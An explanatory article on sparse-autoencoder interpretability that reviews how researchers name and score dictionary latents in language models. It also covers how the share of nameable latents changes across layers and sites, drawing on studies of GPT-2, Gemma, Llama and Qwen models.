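# How the share of nameable dictionary latents varies across a language model's layers and sites

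## What is a nameable latent, and where in a model is it measured?

A language model turns the text it processes into long lists of numbers called activations. A single entry rarely has a single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron of a small model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers often separate such mixtures with a sparse autoencoder, or dictionary, which is a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active directions out of many. Each unit of the dictionary is called a latent, and it has a direction and an activation on each token (a word or a fragment of one). Some latents respond to something a person can describe in a phrase, such as DNA sequences or feminine pronouns, while others respond to text with no pattern that anyone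 has been able to describe.

A latent is nameable when a short description predicts its behaviour to a stated standard. A dictionary's nameable share is the fraction of its sampled live latents that meet this standard, where a live latent is one that activates at all on ordinary text. Models have dozens of layers, and researchers train separate dictionaries at several sites within each layer, so each site has its own nameable share. How the share varies matters to anyone who hopes to check a model by inspecting its latents, because if the unnameable ones cluster at one depth or in one kind of component, the computation there stays opaque even when the rest of the model is legible.

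### Inside a transformer layer

Language models of this kind are transformers, and the usual account of their parts comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). The model first converts each token into a vector. That vector starts the token's residual stream, a running sum that every later component reads from and adds to. Each layer makes two additions, one from an attention block and one from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Leaving out some rescaling steps, and writing $x$ for the stream, the layer computes

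$$x' = x + \text{Attn}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x' + \text{MLP}(x').$$

After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for each possible next token.

Attention is the step that moves information between tokens. An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies every token's stream by a matrix $W_V$ to get a value vector. For each token, it then takes a weighted sum of the value vectors of that token and the ones before it, with weights that depend on how well the tokens match. It multiplies this sum by an output matrix $W_O$ and adds the result to the token's stream. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the MLP as a nonlinear transformation applied to each token separately. The MLP can combine information that attention has brought to a token, but it cannot bring in information from other tokens.

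These steps give three natural places to read activations, called sites: the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream after both additions. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries at all three sites in every layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B models, and released them as *Gemma Scope*. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) covers the same three sites for the Qwen3 models.

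The labels "attention output" and "MLP" are ambiguous. In *Gemma Scope*, "attention output" means the concatenated outputs of all the heads before multiplication by $W_O$. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) read from the same point in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, and they warn readers not to confuse it with the block's final output. They chose this point because each head still occupies its own part of the vector, so they can tell which heads a latent comes from. Since $W_O$ is a linear map, they expect a dictionary trained after it to find the same latents. Bricken and colleagues trained on the 512 neurons inside the MLP, before its last linear map, so their results do not describe the MLP's output after that map. A transcoder differs from both kinds of MLP dictionary because it predicts an MLP's output from its input.

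The residual stream also differs from the other two sites because it holds everything that earlier layers have added and not removed. A residual-stream latent at layer 20 may therefore carry something that layer 3 computed. Halfway through a 50-layer model, roughly 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions, according to Elhage and colleagues. Lieberum and colleagues note that any one block's output is typically a small fraction of the total. A share measured on a block's output describes what that block contributes, while one measured on the stream describes everything present at that depth.

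### How a dictionary splits an activation

Given an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries, a dictionary of width $M$ (much larger than $n$) computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first equation is the encoder. It produces $M$ numbers, one for each latent, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. The second is the decoder, which adds up the directions of the active latents, each scaled by its activation, to give a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training minimises

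$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x)),$$

where the first term measures reconstruction error and the second penalises the use of many latents at once. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) took $S$ to be the sum of the activations. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, penalised the number of active latents directly. The average of that number over tokens is called L0. A third design, TopK, needs no penalty, because it keeps the $K$ largest activations and discards the rest.

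A toy example with invented numbers shows how the loss is calculated. The vectors have two entries, and the dictionary has four latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The encoder takes the dot product of the input with each direction, subtracts 0.5, and sets negative values to zero. The decoder uses the same directions and has no bias. Suppose the token "she" has the vector $x = (3, 1)$. Subtracting 0.5 from the dot products gives 2.5, 0.5, −3.5 and −1.5, so only the first two latents are active. The decoder returns (2.5, 0.5), which differs from the input by (0.5, 0.5), and the squared error is 0.5. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a penalty on the summed activations, the loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8. Training rewards accurate reconstruction from few latents, not meaning, so researchers have to inspect the first latent afterwards to see whether it tracks feminine pronouns.

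Real dictionaries are far larger. Those that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) examined in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* include a set with about 131,000 latents at each layer of Gemma 2 9B's residual stream. An average token activates between 30 and 66 of these, depending on the layer.

Some latents rarely or never fire, and the rule for excluding them changes the denominator of any share of nameable latents. Bricken and colleagues set aside 168 of their 4,096 latents as dead and another 292 as active on fewer than one example in a million, together 11% of the dictionary. The number of dead latents also depends on the text used to test them. When Paulo and colleagues ran the 131,000-latent dictionaries over 10 million tokens of one web corpus, an average of 15% of the latents at each layer never fired, compared with 1% on a corpus closer to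 the one used in training.

### Giving a latent a name and testing it

The standard way to name latents at scale is to show another language model passages on which each latent fires and ask what they have in common. Paulo and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B forty 32-token passages, with the active tokens highlighted and their activation strengths listed, and asked for a concise description.

The choice of passages can decide whether a latent gets a good name. For one latent, examples drawn from the whole range of activation strengths led to a description covering buffers, zones and cushions as well as "buff" and "Buffy", which scored 0.95 on one of the tests described below. A narrower description based only on the strongest examples scored 0.80. For a second latent, the strongest examples led to a clear description of food and leftovers that scored 0.89, while the broad sample led to a vague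 one about prepositions and articles that scored 0.57. So a low score can mean that the naming procedure failed on a latent that does have a name.

Human rating is the oldest test, and Bricken and colleagues trusted it at least as much as any other metric. Rajamanoharan and colleagues showed five raters examples from a latent's full activation range and asked whether it was mostly monosemantic, meaning that it responds to one thing. The raters answered yes, maybe or no, and wrote a short explanation where they could. They rated five latents from each of 81 dictionaries, across three sites and three layers of Gemma 2 9B, for 405 ratings in total. That leaves 45 ratings for each combination of site and layer, spread over dictionaries of different designs, which is a small sample for estimating the share at each layer. Most studies let a language model do the scoring, mainly to reduce cost.

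In simulation, the scoring model sees the description and some text and predicts the latent's activation on every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations $a_t$ and the predicted ones $\hat{a}_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}.$$

A perfect simulation scores 1 and an uninformative one about 0. Among the first five latents in a layer 1 dictionary from Cunningham and colleagues, the description "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and one about the letter W scored 0.55. "Actions performed by a subject or object" sounds reasonable but scored −0.11.

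Detection is a less demanding task, in which the scoring model reads whole passages and predicts which ones activate the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are highlighted, and the scoring model predicts whether they are the active ones. Both are scored by accuracy, and guessing gives about 0.5 when active and inactive cases count equally. Including non-activating text penalises descriptions that are too broad. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open tools for this work, illustrated the problem in July 2024 with a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" would match every activation, but also many passages that don't activate the latent. The description "stop after don't" would produce few false positives but miss the activations after "won't".

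Paulo and colleagues measured the scores these tests give to uninformative descriptions, and how closely the tests' ranking of descriptions matches a human ranking. For the comparison, people graded 81 descriptions against about 700 passages on a four-point scale.

| Test | Random description | Random dictionary | Real latents | Spearman correlation with human grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
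| Detection | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Simulation | −0.02 | not given | 0.29 | 0.60 |

The first three columns of numbers are medians. A "random dictionary" has untrained weights, but its latents still score slightly above chance. Agreement of 0.6 to 0.7 is good enough for comparing large groups of latents, but judgments about any single latent could easily be wrong. *C²R* (2026), a study of a training method for dictionaries, reports higher figures for a narrower question. Three people and GPT-5-mini used written descriptions to predict activations for 30 latents. The people and the model agreed on 97.3% of predictions, and their scores correlated at 0.74. This supports using the model in place of a human scorer, but it doesn't show whether people would find the descriptions apt.

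A latent can also pass one test and fail another. At layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found a latent described as "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters" that scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The scorer could recognise a highlighted URL but could not tell which parts of it would activate the latent. Another latent in the same layer scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is worse than chance. Its description identified the right kind of verb but gave too little context. Both latents are nameable by a fuzzing standard of 0.8, but the first fails on simulation and the second on detection. These tests all concern the text that activates a latent. Intervention scoring, which measures how well a description predicts the effect of altering the latent, can give a different result again.

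A scorer can beat the guessing level of 0.5 on some fuzzing tests without using the description. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public site that hosts dictionaries and their descriptions. For 500 latents of GPT-2 Small, the strongest activation was nearly always at the centre of the test passage. A rule that ignored the description and answered "yes" whenever the centre token was highlighted reached an accuracy of 0.979, against 0.838 for the language models that had done the scoring. (The site had not kept the highlights, so Chen rebuilt them from its code.) There is little sign that the scorers exploited this shortcut, and Chen did not find that it changed the ranking of latents. The choice of passages may still affect the level of the scores. In a separate comparison on 49 latents, one scorer's mean simulation score fell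 from 0.478 on the stored passages to 0.331 on ordinary text, with a rank correlation of 0.73 between the two sets of scores. Passage length and composition also changed, so the centring may not account for the whole drop. Whatever its cause, such a drop can lower the nameable share, because the share depends on how many latents score above a fixed threshold.

### Average score, share and weighted share

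There are several ways to summarise the scores of a dictionary's latents, and they can rank dictionaries differently. Suppose five latents sampled from one dictionary score 0.95, 0.95, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.60, and five from another all score 0.75. Both averages are 0.75. With a threshold of 0.7, the nameable share is 40% in the first dictionary and 100% in the second. With a threshold of 0.9, it is still 40% in the first but zero in the second. An average doesn't show whether a dictionary's latents are all passable or a mix of excellent and poor, and a nameable share is hard to interpret without its threshold.

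In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) test whether people can recognise a latent without a written description of it. They show a person five passages, four of which activate the latent, and ask for the odd one out, so guessing succeeds 20% of the time. People averaged 65% over 56 latents from the MLP outputs of a small model, scoring above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. Paulo and Belrose also question the assumption that every latent a person can understand must have a meaning that fits in a few words. If they are right, the nameable share understates the share of latents that people can recognise.

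A third quantity is the nameable share with each latent weighted by how often it fires. In the first dictionary of the invented example, suppose four latents fire on 1% of tokens each and the fifth, one of those scoring 0.60, fires on 20%. The two nameable latents then account for 2 of every 24 activations, so the weighted share is about 8%, though 40% of the latents are nameable. The two shares could also differ this much in real dictionaries, since *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes latents in them that fire on 10% to 50% of all tokens. Latents can also be weighted by how much the model's output changes when each is removed.

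Bricken and colleagues report that their dictionary recovers 79% of the MLP's contribution to the model's predictive accuracy. They got this number by replacing the MLP's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, which uses every latent, named or not. The number therefore measures how much of the layer's function the dictionary captures, not the effect-weighted share of nameable latents. They caution that not all the latents behind it are cleanly interpretable.

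Most published comparisons between layers report averages. Cunningham and colleagues plot mean simulation scores, and Paulo and colleagues give the median detection and fuzzing score at each layer. SAEBench, a common benchmark for dictionaries, also averages its naming test scores over latents, according to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025). Rajamanoharan and colleagues say the means of their own simulation results clearly fail to capture the variation within each group.

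A share therefore often has to be inferred, and quartiles allow a closer estimate than a mean alone. For the 131,000-latent dictionaries of Gemma 2 9B, the quartiles of the fuzzing scores are 0.67, 0.76 and 0.86. Three quarters of the sampled latents score at least 0.67 and half score at least 0.76, so the share at a threshold of 0.7 is between 50% and 75%.

Kissane and colleagues are unusual in reporting true shares. They inspected 30 randomly chosen live latents in every layer of GPT-2 Small and reported the percentage they judged interpretable. The samples are small, so a measured share of 80% is compatible with a real share anywhere from about 63% to 90%.

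## What do latents respond to in early, middle and late layers?

Researchers often describe a language model's layers as a progression. In early layers, latents respond to particular tokens and short stretches of syntax. In the middle they respond to topics, kinds of reasoning and other abstractions, and in late layers they help to choose the next token. The architecture makes both ends of this picture plausible, because a token's residual stream starts as a vector that encodes the token itself and ends as the model's prediction. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the final step as a sum. Leaving out rescaling, the score (or logit) of each possible next token comes from

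$$\text{logits} = \Big(x_0 + \sum_{l} \text{Attn}_l + \sum_{l} \text{MLP}_l\Big)\, W_U,$$

where $x_0$ is the starting vector, the sums run over all layers, and $W_U$ is a matrix that converts the stream into one score per token. Every block contributes directly to the scores, and an early block can also affect them indirectly by changing what later blocks read. The formula puts no constraint on what a middle block writes, so that part of the picture depends on inspecting latents.

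Some published labels cannot serve as evidence here, because the labeller's prompt described the expected pattern. For *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on layers 4, 30 and 46 of the 48-layer model Qwen3-30B-A3B, and GPT-5.5 wrote a short description of each sampled latent. The prompt contained passages that activate the latent, the tokens it promotes or suppresses, and its depth. The prompt also outlined the usual progression, from token and syntax latents in shallow layers to abstract latents in the middle and output latents in deep layers.

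The prompt presented this outline only as a tiebreaker. But ties are common when the passages are ambiguous, and the outline then biases the description towards the kind expected at that depth. If labels written this way followed the progression, the prompt could be the reason. Relabelling the same latents without the layer number would show how much it affects the labels. Zhuo and colleagues report labels only for layer 30 and draw no conclusion about depth from them, so this is mainly a problem for anyone who reuses the method to compare layers.

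### Latents that fire on a single word

The early part of the picture is the easiest to test, because a program can check whether a latent fires on one word without anyone describing it. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, did this with 3.9 million latents from public dictionaries. The dictionaries cover six models: GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. For each latent, they took the 20 highest activations on record and computed

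$$\text{gap} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1}, \qquad \text{purity} = \frac{n}{20}.$$

Here $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two highest activations, and $n$ is how many of the top 20 fall on the most common token, counting variants such as "Manhattan" and "MANHATTAN" together. Their main rule requires a gap of at least 0.3, a purity of at least 0.6, and a token that begins with a space, which excludes most word fragments. For example, a latent whose two highest activations are 10 and 6, with 14 of its top 20 on "Manhattan", has a gap of 0.4 and a purity of 0.7, so it passes both thresholds.

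In GPT-2 Small, 364 latents pass, and 331 of them (91%) are in layer 0. Layer 1 has 17, and the other ten layers have 16 in total. The layer 0 group includes latents for "triangle", "sovereign" and "Manhattan", and one for "Parks" that also responds to "parking" and "Recreation". Two thirds of the group correspond to tokens ranked between the 1,000th and the 10,000th most common.

The 91% is striking, but the number of latents behind it depends heavily on the rule:

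| Minimum gap | Minimum purity | Whole word required | Latents in GPT-2 Small | As a share of one layer's width | As a share of all 294,912 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.4 | no | 12,847 | 52.3% | 4.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | no | 7,171 | 29.2% | 2.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | no | 4,227 | 17.2% | 1.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | yes | 364 | 1.48% | 0.12% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | yes | 148 | 0.60% | 0.05% |

Cho and colleagues get 1.48% by dividing the 364 latents from all 12 layers by the width of a single layer. As a share of the latents in all 12 layers, 364 is about 0.12%. In layer 0, the 331 latents make up 1.35% of the layer, so the main rule leaves more than 98% of that layer's latents undescribed.

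Most of the fall from 7,171 latents to 364 comes from the whole-word requirement, since 4,227 pass without it. That requirement matters little for the question of depth, because a latent that fires on the fragment "ing" is as much a token detector as one that fires on "Manhattan". A fairer test would show how the 4,227 or the 7,171 are spread over the layers, but the breakdown by layer covers only the 364. Even if all 7,171 were in layer 0, they would make up 29% of that layer's latents.

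The gap criterion can also miss some of the purest token detectors, because a latent that fires equally strongly every time its word appears has two equal top activations and therefore a gap of zero. So the evidence supports only the narrow claim that the latents this rule picks out in GPT-2 Small are nearly all in layer 0. It doesn't show that layer 0 consists mainly of token detectors.

Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, found a much higher share in a 14.5-million-parameter transformer trained on patient records. Each token stands for a medical event, such as a high troponin result or a metformin prescription, rather than a word. In layer 0, 45.7% of the latents fire on exactly one type of event, and the average latent fires on 2.9 types.

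Part of the contrast with GPT-2 Small comes from the number of latents available per token type. The records in this comparison use 220 types of token, and the dictionary has 3,072 latents, or about 14 for every type. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and 24,576 latents in each layer, so at most half of its tokens could have their own latent. The two tests also differ, since one counts all the types that activate a latent and the other looks only at the latent's strongest activations. The 45.7% is good evidence that a dictionary with many more latents than token types will learn token detectors at the input, but weak evidence about how common these detectors are in language models.

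### The 46-fold gap between dictionary families

Cho and colleagues also report that single-word latents are 46 times more common in Gemma 2 9B, with the Gemma Scope dictionaries, than in Llama 3.1 8B, with the Llama Scope dictionaries. This ratio is based on very few latents. The Gemma figure is 0.14% of one layer's width, or about 23 latents in the whole model. A share 46 times smaller, in dictionaries twice as wide, comes to about one latent.

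Cho and colleagues trace the near-absence in Llama to how its dictionaries were prepared. Llama Scope's makers trained them with one activation function and later converted them to another, which changed the distribution of activations that the rule depends on. Cho and colleagues therefore used a second detector for their experiments, one that ignores activations. It compares each latent's direction with the embedding of every vocabulary token and selects latents that align with one token much more closely than with any other. This detector finds 3,759 latents in Gemma 2 9B (0.55% of the model's latents) and 2,872 in Llama 3.1 8B (0.27%), so the gap shrinks from 46-fold to about twofold.

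The second detector selects at most 1% of the latents in any layer, so it cannot distinguish a layer with 1% token-aligned latents from one with 50%. Cho and colleagues compare GPT-2 Small, where layer 0 holds 91% of the single-word latents, with Gemma 2 2B, where it holds 3%, and conclude that the concentration in layer 0 is specific to GPT-2. But the GPT-2 figure comes from the activation rule and the Gemma figure from the capped detector, so the difference between the models could be smaller than it looks. The cap also weakens their finding that six of eight dictionary designs give nearly the same share at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, because all six shares are just under the maximum, between 0.92% and 0.99%.

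Counts below the ceiling are still informative. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first six of 32 layers hold 60% of the selected latents, and the last layer holds only one. This fits the early part of the pattern in a second model. In Gemma 2 9B, the count falls from 157 in layer 4 to 42 in layers 25 and 26, then rises to 141 in the last layer.

### The break after layer 0

Most layer 0 latents do not carry over unchanged to layer 1. Cho and colleagues compared the directions of latents in adjacent layers using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In GPT-2 Small, 86.8% of layer 0 latents have no counterpart in layer 1 with a similarity of at least 0.3, a lenient threshold only about three times the average for random pairs. Between layers 1 and 2, the proportion without a counterpart drops to 16.0%.

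They interpret the break as the point where attention begins to mix information between tokens. The GPT-2 dictionaries read the stream as it enters each layer, so their layer 0 contains only the token's starting vector. On that reading, layer 0 is close to a list of the vocabulary, and its latents reveal little about what the model computes. Gemma 2 2B also has a break, although its dictionaries read the stream after each layer's additions. In that model, the proportion without a counterpart is 82.8% at the first step, 51.9% at the second, and below 5% in later layers.

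Single-word latents carry over to layer 1 better than others. Their similarity to the closest latent in that layer is 10.7 standard deviations above chance, compared with 4.0 for the rest. Some pairs in later layers are nearly identical. For example, layers 5 and 6 both have latents for the names "Cruz", "Matt" and "Scott", and the descriptions in each pair mention the same name. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, a latent that detects a token at layer 6 may only show that earlier layers haven't erased the information about that token.

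Single-word latents should also be the easiest to name, and automatic descriptions do better on them. For GPT-2 Small, 64% of the stored descriptions of single-word latents contain the latent's word, compared with 8% for other latents. The share for single-word latents is 81% at the tightest threshold in the table. A description can still be apt without the word. For example, one Gemma latent fires on "operatorname", a command used in typesetting formulas, and its description is "mathematical operators and functions".

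### Abstraction in the middle layers

For the middle layers there is no equally mechanical test, and the fullest account comes from reading latents one by one. Kissane and colleagues did this for attention outputs in GPT-2 Small. Since each head has its own part of the vector at this site, the relative length of that part in a latent's direction indicates how much the head contributes:

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_{j}\lVert d_{i,j}\rVert},$$

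where $d_{i,k}$ is the part of latent $i$'s direction that belongs to head $k$. For each of the model's 144 heads, one member of the team, Robert Krzyzanowski, inspected the ten latents with the highest share.

In layers 0 to 3, the latents were mostly syntactic. They fired on single tokens or pairs of tokens, and less often on specific verbs and fragments of names, though a few tracked longer context. In layers 4 to 9, they became more complex. Some heads had groups of latents for related verbs, and others had groups for ways of describing a person or thing. The later layers in this range also had latents for reasoning and justification or for relations of time and distance. In layers 10 and 11, the latents became less abstract. Some still concerned counterfactuals and tense, but those in the last layer were mainly syntactic and adjusted grammar or completed common word pairs.

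This supports the usual progression at a different site from the one Cho and colleagues studied, and it rests on human reading instead of a prompted labeller. But it depends on one person's judgment of what counts as abstract, and the ten latents most specific to a head may not be typical of the layer. Most heads are also mixtures, with all ten latents closely related in only 14 of the 144. Head 2 in layer 10, for example, both copies digits and completes web addresses. So "the middle layers are abstract" describes a tendency across very varied latents. The latents remained readable despite the abstraction, since Kissane and colleagues judged most of those they randomly sampled interpretable in every layer.

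In the clinical model, latents respond to a broader range of events at layer 6 than at layer 0. The share confined to one category of event, such as laboratory results or medication, falls from 85.3% at layer 0 to 4.4% at layer 6. At layer 6, only 0.5% of latents fire on a single type of event, and the average latent fires on 29.9 types, about one in seven of all types. Some of these broad latents make clinical sense. One responds to benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, a combination typical of sedated patients on ventilators. But the comparison covers only layers 0 and 6 on one dataset, so it doesn't test whether abstraction falls again near the output.

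A latent that fires on 30 types of event might respond to an abstract concept or to an arbitrary mixture. Sainsbury and colleagues find that 92.2% of layer 6 latents draw more than half of their activations from one category, but they note that the categories are coarse, so this is a weaker property than responding to one thing. The latents are also unstable. When the researchers trained the dictionary three times from different random starting points, 42% of layer 0 latents recurred in every run, compared with only 21% at layer 6. A name given to a layer 6 latent will therefore usually not match any latent in the next dictionary.

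A census by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, shows how to separate a concept from a surface pattern more strictly. They sampled 1,000 latents from each of several dictionaries trained on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read ten passages that strongly activate each latent, all from different documents, and assigned one of three levels:

- Level 0 means that no reusable rule covers at least six of the ten passages.
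- Level 1 means that a surface rule alone explains at least eight. Surface rules include exact tokens, fixed phrases, named entities, punctuation, markup and local syntax.
- Level 2 means that a coherent semantic or functional concept is the best explanation for at least six.

A latent counts as high-level only if it reaches level 2 and no single surface rule could explain it. The judge did not know which dictionary a latent came from.

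In a standard dictionary, 17.2% of latents passed this census as concepts. That fraction is not the nameable share, because a latent that fires on one fixed phrase fails the census but is very easy to name. The fraction does limit what "abstract" can mean, since a layer could be more abstract than earlier layers even if only one in six of its latents passes as a concept.

The result also depends on how the dictionary was trained. Wang and colleagues trained another dictionary on the same layer and text, but gave it the average activation over a stretch of 32 to 512 tokens instead of each token's own activation. In that dictionary, 34.8% of the latents passed, about twice the share in the first. Since the share can change this much at a fixed layer, comparing abstraction across layers can mislead unless the dictionaries are alike.

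Wang and colleagues also tested the distinction by rewriting text. The word "wait" often accompanies backtracking, where a writer abandons a plan and tries another, but it can also be a request to stay put. They chose one backtracking latent from each dictionary and tried it on passages rewritten to keep the change of plan but remove the telltale words. The latent from the averaged dictionary detected 66% of these passages, while those from the two token-level dictionaries detected under 5%. The test is harder on the token-level dictionaries, because the rewriting removed the words that had activated their latents. Still, it can reveal that a latent with a plausible conceptual name depends on a cue word, which reading examples can miss.

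The opposite mistake is also possible after layer 0, where a count of single-token latents can include some that depend on context in quite specific ways. Zhuo and colleagues found a latent at layer 30 that fires only on the symbol "<=", and only where it sets the loop condition of a binary search. By purity alone this is a single-token latent, but a list of tokens would not show that it responds to binary searches.

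Surface patterns remain prominent at layer 30. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has 128 small MLPs, called experts, and uses eight of them for each token. Zhuo and colleagues summarised the descriptions of the latents that each expert mainly drives, and GPT-5.5 sorted the experts into eleven domains. Three of these domains (text form, language, and names and identifiers) contained 36 of the 128 experts, which handle such things as sentence endings, delimiters and garbled characters. The labeller had been prompted to expect abstract latents in middle layers, so the prompt probably did not produce this result.

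### Late layers and the next token

If late latents serve to select the next token, removing one should directly change the output. Cho and colleagues tested this on the latents found by their second detector. Wherever a latent was active, they subtracted its contribution from the residual stream, ran the rest of the model, and measured the change in the next-token score of the latent's own token. They compared each latent with others of similar strength from the same dictionary. The score fell significantly more for the token-aligned latents in 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and dictionary.

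In the Gemma models, removing a latent lowers its token's score more in later layers. With Gemma Scope dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B, the average drop is 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last quarter. In Gemma 2 9B, the correlation between depth and the size of the drop is 0.81. In Llama 3.1 8B, the drop shrinks with depth, from an average of 1.83 at layer 1 to about 1.0 at layer 16 and 0.11 at layer 30.

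One possible reason is that Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score possible next tokens. A latent whose direction matches a token's embedding therefore raises that token's score directly, and in the last layers little later computation can alter this effect. Llama 3.1 8B has separate matrices, so the same kind of latent may have to act through later layers. This would also fit how token-aligned latents become more common near the end of Gemma 2 9B but nearly disappear at the end of Llama.

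Cho and colleagues also report that in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B, removing an early latent disturbs later layers 4 to 16 times as much in total as removing a late one. Much of this difference may arise because early layers have more layers after them. In a 26-layer model, a layer in the first quarter has seven to nine times as many layers after it as one in the last quarter. If the totals are sums over the later layers, that alone could produce most of the difference in three of the four cases. The experiment shows that the effects of early removals spread, but not that they disturb each layer they reach more than late removals do.

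Latents that predict a token also occur before the end of a model. Kissane and colleagues describe a family of induction latents, which complete a sequence that has appeared before. One fires on the second occurrence of a token that was followed by "board" the first time, and promotes "board" as the next token. In GPT-2 Small, induction latents are prominent in a head at layer 5, which is halfway through the model and among the layers whose latents Krzyzanowski found to be increasingly abstract.

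These results also depend on the dictionary family. With Llama Scope, a token's rank among the candidates at the same layer stays within twice its original value for 96% to 98% of removed latents, which suggests that other latents carry the same information. With Gemma Scope on the two Gemma 2 models, the figure is 62% to 71%. The activation function does not seem to cause the difference, because two comparisons on Gemma models gave opposite results. Cho and colleagues suspect the training recipe.

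Even for the same model, the depth profile can depend on which dictionaries are used. In the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 3 1B, token-aligned latents are spread fairly evenly from layer 5 onwards, with between 114 and 150 in every layer. In a second set of dictionaries for that model, they are concentrated in later layers, with 61 or fewer in each of layers 3 to 15 and about 150 in each of layers 18 to 24.

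## Does the nameable share rise or fall with depth?

The most direct evidence suggests that the nameable share falls with depth. In GPT-2 Small, Kissane and colleagues could name about nine in ten attention latents in the first half of the model and about seven in ten in the second half. But this is one small model at one site, and results from other studies vary. Cunningham and colleagues (2023) found that dictionaries lose most of their advantage over simpler methods by the last layer. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that scores for attention fall in deeper layers. Paulo and colleagues found the lowest scores in the earliest layers and little change after that, while *CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) reports the best results in the middle layers.

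| Study | Model | Site | Dictionary | Measure | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues | GPT-2 Small (12 layers) | Attention output | 24,576 latents, or 49,152 at layers 5 and 7 | Share judged interpretable by people, 30 latents per layer | Falls |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Pythia-70M (6 layers) | Residual stream | 1,024 latents | Mean simulation score compared with other methods, 150 latents | Advantage shrinks |
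| He and colleagues | Pythia-160M (12 layers) | Attention output | About 6,000 latents or sparse heads | Automated naming score, 100 units per layer | Falls |
| Paulo and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B (42 layers) | Residual stream | About 131,000 latents | Median fuzzing and detection scores, about 300 latents per layer | Rises, then level |
| Gulko and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B (26 layers, six tested) | Residual stream | About 16,000 latents | Strongest response of any latent to contrasting stories | Highest at layers 10 and 15 |

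Only the first row gives a nameable share. The others give averages, medians or maxima, which can change with depth even if the share does not.

### The count in GPT-2 Small

Two members of Kissane's team rated the latents. For each one, they looked at the 20 passages that activate it most strongly and at random passages with weaker activations. They could also see which earlier tokens contributed to the activation and which output tokens the latent promotes. They were fairly strict, wanting a clear pattern in all 20 top passages that also held in the weaker ones.

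| Layer | Nameable, out of 30 | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 97% | 83–99% |
| 1 | 26 | 87% | 70–95% |
| 2 | 29 | 97% | 83–99% |
| 3 | 23 | 77% | 59–88% |
| 4 | 29 | 97% | 83–99% |
| 5 | 24 | 80% | 63–90% |
| 6 | 23 | 77% | 59–88% |
| 7 | 21 | 70% | 52–83% |
| 8 | 18 | 60% | 42–75% |
| 9 | 23 | 77% | 59–88% |
| 10 | 24 | 80% | 63–90% |
| 11 | 19 | 63% | 46–78% |

The intervals here come from Wilson's formula for a proportion $\hat p$ in a sample of $n$:

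$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

The 95% Wilson interval is 83% to 99% for layer 0 (29 out of 30) and 42% to 75% for layer 8 (18 out of 30). Kissane and colleagues use a more conservative method, which gives 83% to 99.9% and 41% to 77%. The two layers' intervals don't overlap under either method, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap.

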